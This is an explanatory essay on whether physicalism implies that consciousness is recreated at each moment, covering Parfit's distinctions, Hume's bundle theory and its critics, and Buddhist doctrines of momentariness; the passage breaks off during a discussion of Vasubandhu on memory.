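# Does Physicalism Imply That Consciousness Is Recreated at Each Moment?

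## What does it mean to say that consciousness is recreated at each moment?

Most philosophers and scientists who study the mind think that consciousness is something the brain does. Many people reason from this roughly that, since my experience now is what my brain is doing now, and my brain is no longer doing what it did a second ago, the "me" of a second ago is gone and I only remember being it. If that is right, consciousness starts afresh at each moment, and the lasting "I" is an impression created by memory.

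The idea is much older than brain science. Buddhist philosophers in ancient India took a person to be a series of short-lived events, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume, writing in the 1730s, looked for a lasting self and reported finding only perceptions. In the twentieth century, two British philosophers, Derek Parfit and Galen Strawson, argued in different ways that there is less to a lasting self than most people suppose. The psychologist Stanley Klein (2014) asks instead how a person can keep believing in a self that stays the same despite continual physical and psychological change.

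Whether any of this follows from the brain's role in experience depends on what "recreated at each moment" means. The phrase covers at least four claims, and a person can accept some and reject the rest.

### Physicalism and its main forms

Physicalism, formerly called materialism, is the view that everything about the mind, including experience, is either physical or wholly fixed by physical facts. In *Physicalism*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Stoljar (2025) calls it a near-universal position in cognitive science and philosophy. One major reason for holding it is an argument about causes. Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause. When a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, the movement of her arm is a physical event, so it has a physical cause. But her thirst and her belief that the glass holds water also cause the movement, so they must be physical.

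Physicalists disagree about how the mental relates to the physical. Identity theorists hold that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. Pain might be the firing of certain nerve fibres, as lightning is an electrical discharge. A problem for this view is that creatures with very different bodies could presumably feel pain too.

Other physicalists make a looser claim, called supervenience, that two situations that match in every relevant physical respect also match in every mental respect. Some critics find this too loose, because a dualist (someone who believes the mind is not physical) could perhaps accept it. Some philosophers therefore prefer to say that mental facts hold in virtue of physical ones.

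Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing, and a desire to be rid of it. A kind of nerve activity may play this role in humans, while something made of silicon could play it in a Martian. A non-physical state could also play it, so functionalism does not entail physicalism. Most people drawn to functionalism are still physicalists, because they expect that whatever plays the role will turn out to be physical.

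The best-known arguments against physicalism concern consciousness. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she walks out and sees the sky, she seems to learn what seeing blue is like. If she does, the physical facts were not all the facts. Stoljar points out that the argument is less secure than it looks, because nobody knows what Mary could work out from a finished physics, as opposed to today's. But what physicalism implies is a separate question from whether it is true, and both sides of the dispute over Mary can ask it.

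These definitions don't cover who has a mental state or how long that subject lasts, so getting from physicalism to a new self at each moment takes further steps. Accepting physicalism doesn't make the sense of being a self fade, either. Strawson, himself a materialist, writes in *The Sense of the Self*, in the London Review of Books, that philosophical materialists have this sense as strongly as anyone else.

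### Experiences, subjects and two kinds of sameness

An experience is any conscious state, meaning a state that there is something it is like to be in. Tasting coffee is an experience, unlike digesting it. A subject is whoever or whatever has an experience.

Most people find it obvious that every experience needs a subject. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, compares an experience to the grin of the Cheshire Cat in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which remains after the cat has vanished. This is absurd because a grin is something that a face does, and a pain with nobody in pain looks absurd for the same reason. Yet when Madden sits back with his eyes closed and attends only to what is there, he finds a hum of bodily sensation, a reddish-orange glow, a distant engine and a stale taste of coffee, but no owner of them. Some philosophers conclude that experiences have no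 owners. Others think the owner is something this sort of attention does not reveal, such as a brain or a living animal. The word "subject" is neutral between these views.

The word "same" is also ambiguous. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, separates two meanings with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, which makes them qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it no longer looks like the white ball it used to be, but it is numerically identical with it because it is one and the same ball. Persistence is numerical identity over time, meaning that one and the same thing exists at different times. People who say that a man "is not the same person" since his accident usually mean that he has changed a great deal, not that he has died.

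Given this distinction, constant change does not show that a person is replaced at each moment. The textbook chapter *What Makes You You* imagines a reader who objects, "I'm changing every second," and concludes that someone else must have begun the sentence. But change shows only that the reader is not exactly the same in every respect. Saying that the reader was one way and is now another assumes a single reader throughout. That assumption could still be false, because similarity does not rule out replacement. A replacement could resemble its predecessor as closely as one new white ball resembles another.

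Parfit uses two relations, rather than similarity, to link a person's earlier and later moments. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links between times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention formed earlier, or keeping a belief. Connectedness comes in degrees. By Parfit's rough measure, it is *strong* when the number of direct links over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

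Parfit needs the chain because identity must be transitive and strong connectedness is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives an old example. A student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers her career in law but nothing of her youth. If identity consisted in direct memory, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the old woman would not be the student, which is impossible. The old woman is still continuous with the student through the lawyer. Continuity also holds through dreamless sleep, when a person isn't remembering anything, since the beliefs they wake up with are mostly there because they had them during the night.

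### Four claims about a five-note tune

Suppose that someone hears a tune of five notes, each half a second long, and recognises it at the end. To say that the listener's consciousness was recreated at each moment could mean any of these:

- The *dependence claim*: each experience exists only because of physical activity going on at or around that time.
- The *frames claim*: experience comes in separate episodes, one after another, and not as an unbroken process.
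- The *new-subject claim*: the subject of an experience lasts no longer than that experience.
- The *no-further-fact claim*: once the physical and psychological relations between moments are in place, no extra fact settles whether the same subject is present.

If the dependence claim is true, the listener hears the third note only because of what the brain is doing at about the time it sounds. The brain activity behind hearing the first note cannot keep the hearing going by itself, so an anaesthetic that stopped the relevant activity after the third note would end the hearing there. Similarly, a candle flame needs wax vapour and oxygen at every instant, and the hot gas that made up the flame a moment ago has already drifted off. Still, people would say that a candle left burning from dusk to midnight had one flame all evening.

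The frames claim is that the listener's experience is a series of separate episodes. There may be five, one for each note, or dozens, too short for the listener to tell apart. *Temporal Experience*, an essay on the philosophy of time, describes a picture that many people find natural, in which perception is like a video camera feeding a screen and one state replaces another as the scene changes. On the rival picture, hearing is a single process in which the first note swells, holds and gives way to the second without a break. Psychologists and neuroscientists can hope to find evidence for one or the other.

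If each note is a separate experience, the new-subject claim implies that a different subject hears each one. Five subjects begin and end within two and a half seconds, and the last seems to remember hearing the first four notes. Parfit, drawing on Locke and Kant, says such a succession could go unnoticed if memories passed from one subject to the next "like a baton in a relay race". He has immaterial selves in mind, but the same could be true of subjects of any kind. The number of subjects depends on how long an experience lasts. If hearing the whole tune is one experience, one subject hears all of it and ends when the experience ends. Any view that accepts the new-subject claim is a momentary-self view, which some writers call empty individualism. Strawson defends a version of it.

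The no-further-fact claim is harder to picture, and Parfit explains it with a club. A club meets for some years and then stops. Years later, a few of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. Is it the old club, or a new one just like it? If no rule of the club covers the case, there may be no answer, even if we know everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question *empty* because the two answers describe the same events in different words.

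A complete account of hearing the tune would include every event in the listener's brain, how each event led to the next, and how the memory of the first four notes affects the experience of the fifth. According to the no-further-fact claim, this account leaves nothing out, so there is no additional fact about whether the subject at the end is *really* the subject from the beginning. Many people feel strongly that there must be such a fact. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes them as thinking that any future experience must be either wholly theirs or not theirs at all.

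### Accepting one claim and rejecting the others

A listener could accept only the dependence claim. For example, a physicalist might think that hearing is an unbroken process in the brain, that the same person hears all five notes, and that the person's persistence is a further fact beyond the continuity of brain and mind. Anticriterialism is the view that such continuity is evidence of persistence but does not guarantee it.

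The frames claim does not imply the new-subject claim. One living animal could have five separate episodes of hearing, just as one man can have five separate sneezes. The new-subject claim does not imply the frames claim either. Suppose that experience flows without a break from waking until dreamless sleep, and that a subject lasts exactly as long as its experience. Then a single subject hears the tune and everything else that day, and a different one wakes up the next morning.

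Someone could accept the new-subject claim and deny that experience depends on the brain. For example, a believer in immaterial souls might think that a new soul hears each note and inherits the previous soul's memories, with no brain activity needed.

The no-further-fact claim and the new-subject claim are the easiest pair to confuse, since both seem to take something away from the lasting "I". Parfit accepts the former, but he does not conclude that people last only for a moment. He thinks that people persist, as nations do, and that their persistence just consists in the continuity of their brains, bodies and mental lives. Pollock (2020), in a doctoral thesis, goes further and argues that the question of whether a person persists is always empty. On this view, what we naturally describe as one lasting person could be described just as accurately as a series of momentary persons, so "five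 subjects heard the tune" is no more accurate than "one subject heard the tune". Anyone who believes that the first hearer has gone out of existence, and that it is a mistake to say otherwise, has to reject Pollock's view.

### Why the differences matter to people

The claims have different implications for how people think about sleep, death and their own future. For someone who accepts only the dependence claim, the interruption of experience in dreamless sleep is no more alarming than a pause in a conversation. For someone who accepts the new-subject claim, the subject who wakes is not the one who fell asleep. The new-subject claim also changes how death looks, because many people fear death as the end of a subject, and that would already have happened several times during the tune.

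In Parfit's most famous case, a machine on Earth records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body. A second machine, on Mars, builds a perfect copy out of new matter. The copy remembers pressing the button on Earth and has the cut on the lip from that morning's shave. Some people think this is a fast way to travel, and others think the traveller dies and a double arrives. A believer in the new-subject claim may reply that ordinary life already works that way, second by second. Parfit argues on other grounds that being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, and the copy has both.

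Selfish concern for the future raises the same issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes surgeons who are about to put one person's brain into another person's head. The patient who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of the two people pays a large sum beforehand. If both are entirely selfish, which of them has a reason to pay seems to depend on which of them the patient will be. But it may depend only on whose memories, beliefs and intentions the patient will have, whether or not that settles who the patient is.

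The question also matters for promises and blame, over years rather than seconds. Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In middle age he begs her to. Parfit thinks that she might reasonably refuse, on the view that she made her promise to the young man she married and that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from it.

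## What did Hume conclude when he found no lasting self?

In *Of personal identity*, a short section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues against unnamed philosophers who think that we are conscious of a self at every moment. They are also certain that the self is perfectly simple, meaning it has no parts, and perfectly identical, meaning it lasts through time without any change or interruption. Perfect identity is a much stricter standard than numerical identity, since a white billiard ball painted red no longer meets it.

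Cottrell (2015), in *Minds, Composition, and Hume's Skepticism in the Appendix*, suggests picturing a still photograph beside a running film reel. A self with perfect identity would be like the photograph, which stays exactly the same while the frames go by. Hume says that when he looks for such a self, he finds only a succession of perceptions, like the frames of the reel.

### Looking for an impression of the self

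Hume calls anything present to the mind a *perception*. Some perceptions are *impressions*, meaning sensations, passions and emotions. The rest are *ideas*, the fainter images we have when we remember or imagine. It is a basic rule of his philosophy that every idea comes from some impression. Someone who has never tasted pineapple, for instance, has no proper idea of its taste. His first argument applies this rule to the self:

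1. If we have an idea of the self, some impression gave rise to it.
2. The self supposedly stays the same throughout a person's life, so that impression would have to stay the same throughout life too.
3. No impression does. Pain and pleasure, grief and joy come one after another and never all exist at once.
4. So we have no idea of such a self.

The second step is the weak one. The Oxford philosopher David Pears (1993), in *Hume on Personal Identity*, points out that our eyes are a constant source of what we see, yet we don't need a constant impression of them to have an idea of them. The impression only has to be available. By the same reasoning, an occasional glimpse of a constant self might be enough to give us the idea of one.

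Hume says that when he looks inward, he doesn't get even a glimpse of a lasting self. He always comes upon some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or hatred, and never observes anything else. "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception," he writes. If someone else seriously claims to perceive something simple and continuing in himself, Hume allows that this person may be right and that the two of them may just be different. He then sets such people aside and generalizes from his own case to the rest of mankind.

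Hume's report is plausible, and Madden got much the same result when he searched with his eyes closed. But neither search rules out an owner of the perceptions that introspection doesn't reveal, and Hume's wording sometimes allows for one. In an anonymous summary of his own book, Hume says only that the soul is a train of perceptions "as far as we can conceive it". Cottrell notes that scholars disagree about whether this phrase is ordinary modesty or a real limit on the claim.

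Hume has another reason for thinking that perceptions don't need an owner. We can tell any perception apart from any other and think of it without the other. He infers that it could exist without the other, and without anything else to support it, though this inference later causes him trouble.

### The bundle and the theatre

Hume concludes that a person is "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions" in constant movement. We can't turn our eyes without changing what we perceive, and our thoughts change faster than our sight. He compares the mind to a theatre in which perceptions appear, mingle and slip away.

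Then he warns the reader not to take the comparison too far. A theatre has a stage and a building that remain between performances, but Hume says the mind consists only of the performances, and we have no notion at all of a place where they happen. He repeats the point in the anonymous summary, where he says that perceptions "compose the mind, not belong to it". Similarly, he thinks our idea of a peach is just the idea of a certain taste, colour, shape and so on, with no further idea of a thing that has them.

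So if all the perceptions stop, no self remains. Hume writes that during sound sleep he "may truly be said not to exist", and that he would be annihilated if death removed his perceptions for good. The claim about sleep is less eccentric than it sounds, since Strawson argues in *Metaphysics* that Descartes also thought a mind cannot exist without conscious experience. Descartes therefore held that the mind is always thinking, even in sleep, and John Locke replied that we have evidence against this every time we nod off. Hume shares Descartes's view that there is no mind without experience, but agrees with Locke that experience sometimes stops.

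On the bundle view, a person lasts as long as the bundle does, perhaps with gaps for sleep. A bundle can include perceptions from many years, so this is not a momentary-self view, although no part of the bundle stays the same throughout. Hume doesn't clearly accept the frames claim either. He says that perceptions follow one another with inconceivable speed, but he also says that they mingle, and he calls them distinct because we can think of them separately. He doesn't report noticing any breaks between them. Strawson thinks readers are also wrong to take Hume to deny that there are subjects of any kind, even short-lived ones. Strawson reads Hume as a genuine sceptic who did not commit himself.

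### Why people believe in a lasting self

Hume thinks nearly everyone believes in a constant self, though nobody finds one, because of a mistake we make about all sorts of things. We take a series of closely related objects for a single object, because running through the series feels almost the same as watching one unchanging object. In both cases the mind moves along smoothly.

Hume notes that if someone removes a tiny part from a lump of matter, it is strictly a different lump, but we barely notice and call it the same. We judge a change by its proportion to the whole, so adding a mountain to a planet makes no difference to us, while adding a few inches to a small body might. We are also more likely to call a thing the same if it changes slowly than if it changes suddenly. We call a ship the same after repairs have replaced much of its timber, because the parts still serve a common purpose,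 and we call an oak the same though it may not keep a single particle from when it was a small plant. A parish can even rebuild a ruined brick church in stone, to a modern design, and call it the same church.

Sometimes we do notice the differences, but Hume says we can't keep this up for long, so we give in and invent something to justify treating the series as one thing. He thinks the notions of a soul, a self and a substance come from this.

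He then asks whether there is a real bond among a person's perceptions, or whether we only feel a bond among our ideas of them. He had argued earlier in the *Treatise* that we never observe a real connection between any two things, even a cause and its effect. We see one thing regularly follow another and get into the habit of expecting it. So the bond we ascribe to our perceptions must come from how easily our ideas of them lead to one another. Three relations generally have this effect: resemblance, causation and contiguity (closeness in time or place). Hume drops contiguity, saying that it matters little in the case of the mind.

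Memory helps produce the identity we believe in by creating resemblance among our perceptions. When someone remembers yesterday's toothache, the memory is an image of the toothache and so resembles it. A life full of memories therefore contains many perceptions that resemble earlier ones, so we easily pass along the series and take it for one continuing thing.

Causation links perceptions whether or not they resemble each other. An impression leaves an idea, the idea sets off a new impression, and one thought drives out another. Hume compares the soul to a republic, whose members are bound by ties of government and give rise to the people who succeed them. A republic can replace all its members and change its laws and constitution and still be the same republic. Likewise, a person can change in character and beliefs "without losing his identity". The causal links also explain why we care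 now about our past and future pains.

With causation, memory has a different role. We need memory to learn that there are causes, and so to discover that our perceptions form a causal chain. But once we know this, we can extend the chain to times we have forgotten. Hume asks who can say what he was thinking and doing on 1 January 1715, 11 March 1719 and 3 August 1733. Most people can't, but they don't conclude that somebody else was living their life on those days. So Hume does not think that identity consists in memory alone. Joseph Butler had attacked that view in 1736, arguing that memory presupposes identity.

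Hume calls the identity of the mind "fictitious" but also says that a person can change without losing it. He probably means that only *perfect* identity is a fiction. By that standard no ship, oak or river lasts either, so someone could accept everything Hume says about perceptions, reject his standard, and still believe that people persist. Hume thinks that many disputes about identity are merely verbal, because the relations between perceptions can weaken little by little and no rule fixes the point at which identity ends. This is close to the no-further-fact claim that Parfit later defended.

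### Second thoughts in the Appendix

At the end of 1740, Hume published the third volume of the *Treatise* with an appendix on the first two volumes. In the appendix, he says that when he reread the section on personal identity, he found himself in a labyrinth and did not know how to correct his opinions or make them consistent.

Hume still thinks his arguments against a simple, unchanging self are strong, and he adds to them. He imagines a mind reduced below the life of an oyster, with a single perception, such as hunger, and asks whether it contains anything else, such as a self or substance that has the hunger. If not, he says, adding more perceptions won't supply one.

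But having separated all the perceptions, he has to say what joins them, and here, he writes, "all my hopes vanish". He names two principles that he can neither reconcile nor give up:

- All our distinct perceptions are distinct existences.
- The mind never perceives any real connection among distinct existences.

Hume says there would be no difficulty if perceptions belonged to something simple and individual, or if we perceived real connections among them. A real connection would make it impossible for one perception to exist without the other. Hume can accept neither possibility, so he pleads "the privilege of a sceptic" and leaves the problem for others, or himself, to solve later.

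The two principles don't contradict each other, though. If no perception needs any other, we should expect never to perceive a connection that would make one need another. The principles must conflict with some third belief, and Hume doesn't say what it is. Siakel (2018), in *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections in the Treatise and Enquiry*, says there are over thirty incompatible interpretations. Many of them disagree about whether Hume was worried about what actually joins perceptions into a mind or about why we *believe* they are joined.

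In *The Evident Connexion*, Strawson starts from Hume's statement in the introduction to the *Treatise* that the essence of the mind is unknown to us. Strawson takes this literally. On his reading, Hume claimed that the bundle is all we can *know* of the mind, not that it is all there is. Hume's account of our belief in identity relies on ideas leading to one another in regular patterns, and Strawson thinks Hume came to see that something must underlie these patterns. Either a simple substance or real connections could do so, which fits the two ways out that Hume mentions.

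A critical review of *The Evident Connexion* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this would be far too large a problem, since Hume says he has found only one considerable mistake. He uses the association of ideas throughout the *Treatise*, and he was proud enough of it to claim the title of inventor. If association needed something underneath it, most of the *Treatise* would need rewriting. The reviewer thinks Hume could simply accept association as a basic fact.

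The reviewer suggests that the problem comes from looking inward. To survey my perceptions, I have to form new ideas of them. Associations among these new ideas lead me to believe that the perceptions I am surveying belong to one mind, but this doesn't explain why I believe that the new ideas belong to it too.

Cottrell finds a similar difficulty in the mind itself. On his reading, Hume thinks that several perceptions form a whole only if the mind connects them, and that connecting them takes a further perception. A further perception can connect some of a mind's perceptions but not all of them, because none would be left over to do the connecting. If Cottrell is right, Hume had good arguments that the mind is a whole made of its perceptions and an equally good argument that it isn't.

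Pears attributes a different worry, about telling two minds apart, to the philosopher Don Garrett. On Hume's account, perceptions have no location in space, so nearness in space can't help to settle which mind they belong to. Suppose that two people have exactly similar headaches at the same time, after exactly similar thoughts. The headaches could then have all the same relations to other perceptions, and Hume would have no reason to assign one to the first person and the other to the second.

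Pears thinks the problem is more basic. He says my headache could not have been yours, whereas Hume treats perceptions like stars, which might have belonged to a different constellation. Garrett replies that Hume shows no sign in the Appendix of doubting his account of individual perceptions.

The text does not settle the matter, and Pears himself calls it an extreme case of too little evidence for too many interpretations. Siakel looks to Hume's later writing instead. In 1746 Hume wrote to the Scottish judge Lord Kames that Kames's way of explaining personal identity was more satisfactory than any that had occurred to him. Siakel argues that by 1748, when Hume published his first *Enquiry*, he had stopped asking for real connections and was content with those we feel when one thought leads to another.

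### Reid's objection that thoughts need a thinker

Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher, thought that Hume had gone wrong much earlier in his argument. In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he complained that Hume reduced the mind to a bundle of thoughts and passions without any subject. "I am something that thinks, and acts, and suffers," Reid wrote. He held that his thoughts, actions and feelings change every moment, but that the self that has them is permanent.

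Hume's view does seem to allow a headache that nobody has, like the Cheshire Cat's grin without the cat.

Balog, in *The Illusion of the Enduring Self*, replies that the bundle theorist can accept that there are subjects. Every experience has a subject, but the subject's existence consists only in experiences and the relations among them. According to Cottrell, Hume's view is that to have a perception is to be a whole that includes it. My headache is mine because it is part of the bundle that I am. Even the oyster's hunger has a subject on this view, though that subject contains nothing except the hunger.

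Balog also doubts that a separate self would explain much. If the self were a pincushion and experiences were pins, sticking two pins into it would relate them only by putting them in the same cushion. For the sight of a violinist and the sound of the violin to be part of one person's experience, they have to be experienced together, and once they are, Balog sees nothing left for a separate self to explain.

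Defenders of Reid's view are unlikely to be satisfied. The contemporary philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin says that experience presents something *to* someone, and that this makes no sense without a subject. Balog answers that bundle theorists accept a subject, and that the idea of a subject separate from its experiences, like a spectator at a show, is only a picture. The reply is still somewhat strange, because a bundle that contains a pain is not obviously something that feels pain. But Reid's argument also has a gap, because even if every thought needs a thinker, each thought could have a different one rather than all belonging to one permanent thinker.

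### Brain events and bundles

None of Hume's arguments that the self is a bundle of perceptions assumes that the mind is physical. They start from what he can observe in himself, and he would observe the same perceptions whether they took place in a brain or in a soul. He says that we have no impression of any substance, "either material or spiritual". In an essay on immortality, he argues that an immaterial substance could lose its memory or consciousness as a material one could, so having a soul would not guarantee that the person survives. Balog points out that someone who thinks experiences are not physical can still hold that the self is nothing more than those experiences.

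Hume accepted something like the dependence claim. According to Siakel, he thought experiments had shown that perceptions depend on the brain, as a matter of fact. But he kept this separate from his claim that perceptions *could* exist independently, and he didn't use their dependence on the brain to argue that the self is a bundle of perceptions.

A physicalist can add that every perception is a brain event. This helps with the two headaches, because one is in my skull and the other is in yours. Pears (2004), in *Hume's Recantation of His Theory of Personal Identity*, thinks that Hume's theory lacked a tie to a particular body. On his reading, Hume could not use such a tie because Hume began with purely mental materials and was not entitled to assume that bodies exist.

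Events don't form a bundle just by occurring in the same brain, however. Many brain events aren't experiences, and a brain might contain more than one bundle. Balog describes an argument in which Parfit starts with real patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have separated, then imagines a person whose two hemispheres each have their own stream of experience. If that is possible, one brain can have experiences that are not all experienced together.

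The same problem arises over time. *Hume's Causal Account of the Self* (1990) argues that bodily continuity can separate one person's series of perceptions from another's, but that a single mind also needs its perceptions to form a causally integrated system. A physicalist could agree, or could say instead that the perceptions must flow into one another, or that later ones must include memories of earlier ones. All of these relations could hold between brain events, so knowing that experiences are brain events does not tell us which relation makes this morning's experiences and tonight's part of the same bundle.

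## How did Buddhist philosophers explain a person made of momentary events?

Hume could not say what joins a person's perceptions into one mind. Buddhist philosophers in India worked on a similar problem more than a thousand years before him, and most of them thought the answer was cause and effect.

Buddhist philosophers had a religious reason to take up this question. The Buddha taught that people suffer because they cling to a lasting self that doesn't exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind in Indian Buddhist Philosophy* (2009), he asked his followers to think of every sensation and every state of consciousness, "This is not my self." He described a person as five groups of constantly changing things, the *aggregates*: the body, feelings, the recognition of objects, dispositions such as intentions and habits, and consciousness.

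This teaching, known as no-self, was awkward for people who also believed in rebirth and karma, the principle that good and bad deeds have consequences for whoever does them, often in a later life. If no self passes from one life to the next, it is hard to see why anyone should suffer for what an earlier person did.

### The lamp that burns all night

*The Questions of King Milinda*, which scholars date to between about 100 BC and AD 200, gives an early answer. It is a conversation between a monk, Nāgasena, and a Greek king in north-west India, probably the historical king Menander. Maria Heim, who recently translated the book, told the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* that nobody knows whether the conversation took place.

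When the king asks Nāgasena his name, he gives it but adds that it is only a name, with no lasting person behind it. The king asks how, then, anyone can be guilty of anything. Nāgasena asks him about the chariot he came in. The wheels are not the chariot, and neither is the axle or the frame. "Chariot" is a convenient name for parts in a certain arrangement, and "Nāgasena" is a convenient name for a body, feelings, thoughts and so on.

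The chariot comparison explains how a person can consist of parts at one time. The king also asks whether someone who is born stays the same or becomes another, and Nāgasena answers, "Neither the same nor another." The king thinks he is a different person from the baby he once was. Nāgasena points out that, if so, the grown man never had a mother or a teacher, and a criminal whose hands are cut off as punishment is not the person who committed the crime.

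Nāgasena then asks whether a lamp could burn all night, and the king says it could. The king denies that the flame in the first watch of the night is the same flame as in the second, but he also denies that there is a different lamp in each watch. Nāgasena says that a person continues in the same way, with one stage passing away as the next arises. He also gives the example of milk, which turns into curds, then butter, then ghee, and the curds come from the milk but are not the same thing as the milk.

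The lamp comparison also appears in the Chinese version of the dialogue, the *Nāgasena Bhikṣu Sūtra*. Heim thinks the two versions may go back to a lost original, so the comparison is probably older than either.

Hanner (2016), in *Moral Agency under the No-Self Premise*, discusses two ways to resolve the apparent contradiction in "neither the same nor another". Matthew Kapstein, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, thinks that Nāgasena uses "same" in two senses, so the adult is unlike the baby but continuous with it. Mark Siderits, a philosopher who writes on Buddhism, distinguishes two levels of truth. In everyday terms, the baby and the adult are the same person. Strictly speaking, there are no persons, only bodily and mental events that cause one another, so there is nothing that could be the same or different.

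Both readings leave unclear exactly which links matter. Nāgasena says all the stages of his life belong together because of his body, but he also uses the lamp to explain rebirth, in which the body is lost. It is also not enough for one life to begin as another ends, since many babies begin life at the moment a man dies and he is not reborn as all of them. Kapstein concludes that some kind of psychological continuity must be involved.

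### How impermanence became momentariness

Nāgasena does not say how long any one flame lasts, but the scholars of the Abhidharma, a movement that turned the Buddha's teachings into a precise technical system, did try to say how long things last. They analysed experience into brief physical and mental events called *dharmas*, of which the Theravāda school eventually listed eighty-two kinds. The Buddha had taught that everything in ordinary life is impermanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abhidharma* explains that these scholars took him to mean that things perish almost as soon as they arise, which is the doctrine of momentariness.

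The two schools whose Abhidharma collections survive disagreed about which things are momentary. The Sarvāstivādins, who were strong in north-west India, held that both mental and material things are. They defined a moment as the smallest unit of time. Their texts give different lengths for it, which convert to roughly 0.13 to 13 milliseconds, well below most laboratory estimates of a perceptual moment. Side's *The Buddhist understanding of momentariness* gives another traditional measure, one sixty-fifth of a finger-snap.

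The Theravādins, whose school spread through Sri Lanka and parts of south-east Asia, held that only mental events are momentary and that matter lasts for sixteen or seventeen mind-moments. This number probably comes from their analysis of perception. When something comes into view, the mind stirs for two moments, then spends one moment each on turning towards the object, seeing it, taking it in and investigating it. It then reacts for up to seven moments and holds on to the object for one or two more. If matter perished as fast as thoughts do, the object would be gone before the mind had finished perceiving it.

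The Sarvāstivādins said that everything arises, endures, decays and ceases within one moment, and critics asked how a moment with no parts could contain four stages. The Theravādins avoided this problem because they treated a moment as divisible. But they held that a mental event arises, endures and then ceases, so a critic could ask why it endures that long and no longer. The Sautrāntikas concluded that nothing endures even briefly.

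Applied to the mind, momentariness is a strong version of the frames claim, since it divides experience into separate events. But these events form a *santāna*, or continuum, an unbroken series in which each event helps to cause the next. They follow one another so quickly that we mistake the series for a single lasting thing, just as we see a rapid series of still pictures as one moving picture.

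The Theravādins thought that the series continues even in dreamless sleep, when the mind rests in a state where one kind of mental event keeps repeating. So, unlike Hume, they did not have to say that a sound sleeper has ceased to exist. Other schools had more trouble with certain deep meditative states in which all awareness was thought to stop. If every mental event needs an earlier mental event to cause it, nothing should be able to start the mind again. The later Yogācāra school solved this by proposing a hidden "store consciousness" that continues during these states.

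### Two arguments that nothing lasts

The most influential Abhidharma writer was Vasubandhu, who lived in the fourth or fifth century and wrote a *Treasury of the Abhidharma* with his own critical commentary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* credits him with a new argument for momentariness, which starts from the idea that nothing causes destruction:

1. A cause produces something real.
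2. The destruction of a thing would produce only its non-existence, which is not something real.
3. So nothing causes a thing to be destroyed. If it ends, it does so by its own nature.
4. A thing's nature can't change. If it is a thing's nature to end, it ends as soon as it exists, and if it isn't, it never ends.
5. Things do end, so they end as soon as they exist.

A defender of momentariness can answer the objection that a hammer destroys a pot by saying that the pot was ending all the time anyway, and that at each moment a new and very similar pot replaced it. The hammer changes what comes next, so that a heap of shards follows the last pot.

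This accounts for the hammer, but the fourth step is still weak. A uranium atom decays without any outside trigger, so in a sense it ends by its own nature. Yet it can last for billions of years before it decays, and physicists find no difference between an atom that will decay today and one that will not. Vasubandhu could object that nothing then explains why the atom decays when it does. He may be right, but that is no reason to think it decays immediately.

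The fourth step also assumes that nothing changes. Vasubandhu argues that if a thing became different, it would have to differ from itself. This seems to confuse the two kinds of sameness that Parfit separated, since a white billiard ball can become red and still be one and the same ball. But Vasubandhu thinks there is no ball that has a colour, only elements such as colour and solidity, so when red replaces white, one element has gone and another has arrived. Anyone who thinks there is also a ball has no reason to agree.

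Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist logician of perhaps the sixth or seventh century, gave a different argument, which starts from the claim that to exist is to be able to produce effects. Something that exists and never changes must produce its effects either all at once or one after another. If it produces them all at once, it can do nothing afterwards, and so it no longer exists. If it produces them in sequence, then either it already had the power to produce the second effect when it produced the first, or it gained that power later. In the first case nothing explains the delay, and in the second it changed. Dharmakīrti concluded that nothing real can last without changing.

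Vasubandhu had already used similar reasoning against belief in a creator. If it is God's nature to create a certain tree, and God's nature never changes, the tree should always have been there.

Philosophers of the Nyāya school, Hindu logicians who were the Buddhists' main opponents, replied that a cause needs other conditions to produce its effect. A grain of rice in a storehouse can sprout, but only when it has soil and water. Dharmakīrti's side answered that if the water makes a difference to the grain, the grain has changed, and if it makes no difference, it does not help the grain sprout.

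Dharmakīrti's argument works only if whatever has the power to produce an effect produces it immediately, and the Nyāya philosophers had no reason to accept that. A key hanging on a hook already has the power to open a certain lock. Putting it in the lock doesn't give it a new power, but only puts it in the right place.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would rule out only things that last without changing. The Nyāya philosophers had reason to worry about it because they believed in an eternal soul. But an ordinary person changes all the time, so to show that a person lasts only a moment, Dharmakīrti would also need Vasubandhu's claim that nothing survives a change. Both arguments apply to pots as much as to minds.

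### Memory without a rememberer

Suppose a man remembers a raspberry sorbet he tasted years ago. If the tasting lasted a fraction of a second, it is difficult to see how it can have any effect now. The Sarvāstivādins, named for their view that all things exist, answered that past events are still real and can contribute to later ones. Vasubandhu sided with the Sautrāntikas, who thought that only the present is real and explained the effect through "seeds".

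The sorbet example comes from Das (2023), *Vasubandhu on the First Person*. While tasting the sorbet, the man attends to it and labels it as purple and crunchy, which leaves a trace in his continuum. The trace is also momentary, but it produces another like itself, and so on for years. Eventually, unless something such as illness, grief or distraction prevents it, one of the traces gives rise to a conscious memory, though nothing has lasted from the tasting until then. Similarly, a fruit comes from a long series of changes that began with a planted seed, not directly from the seed.

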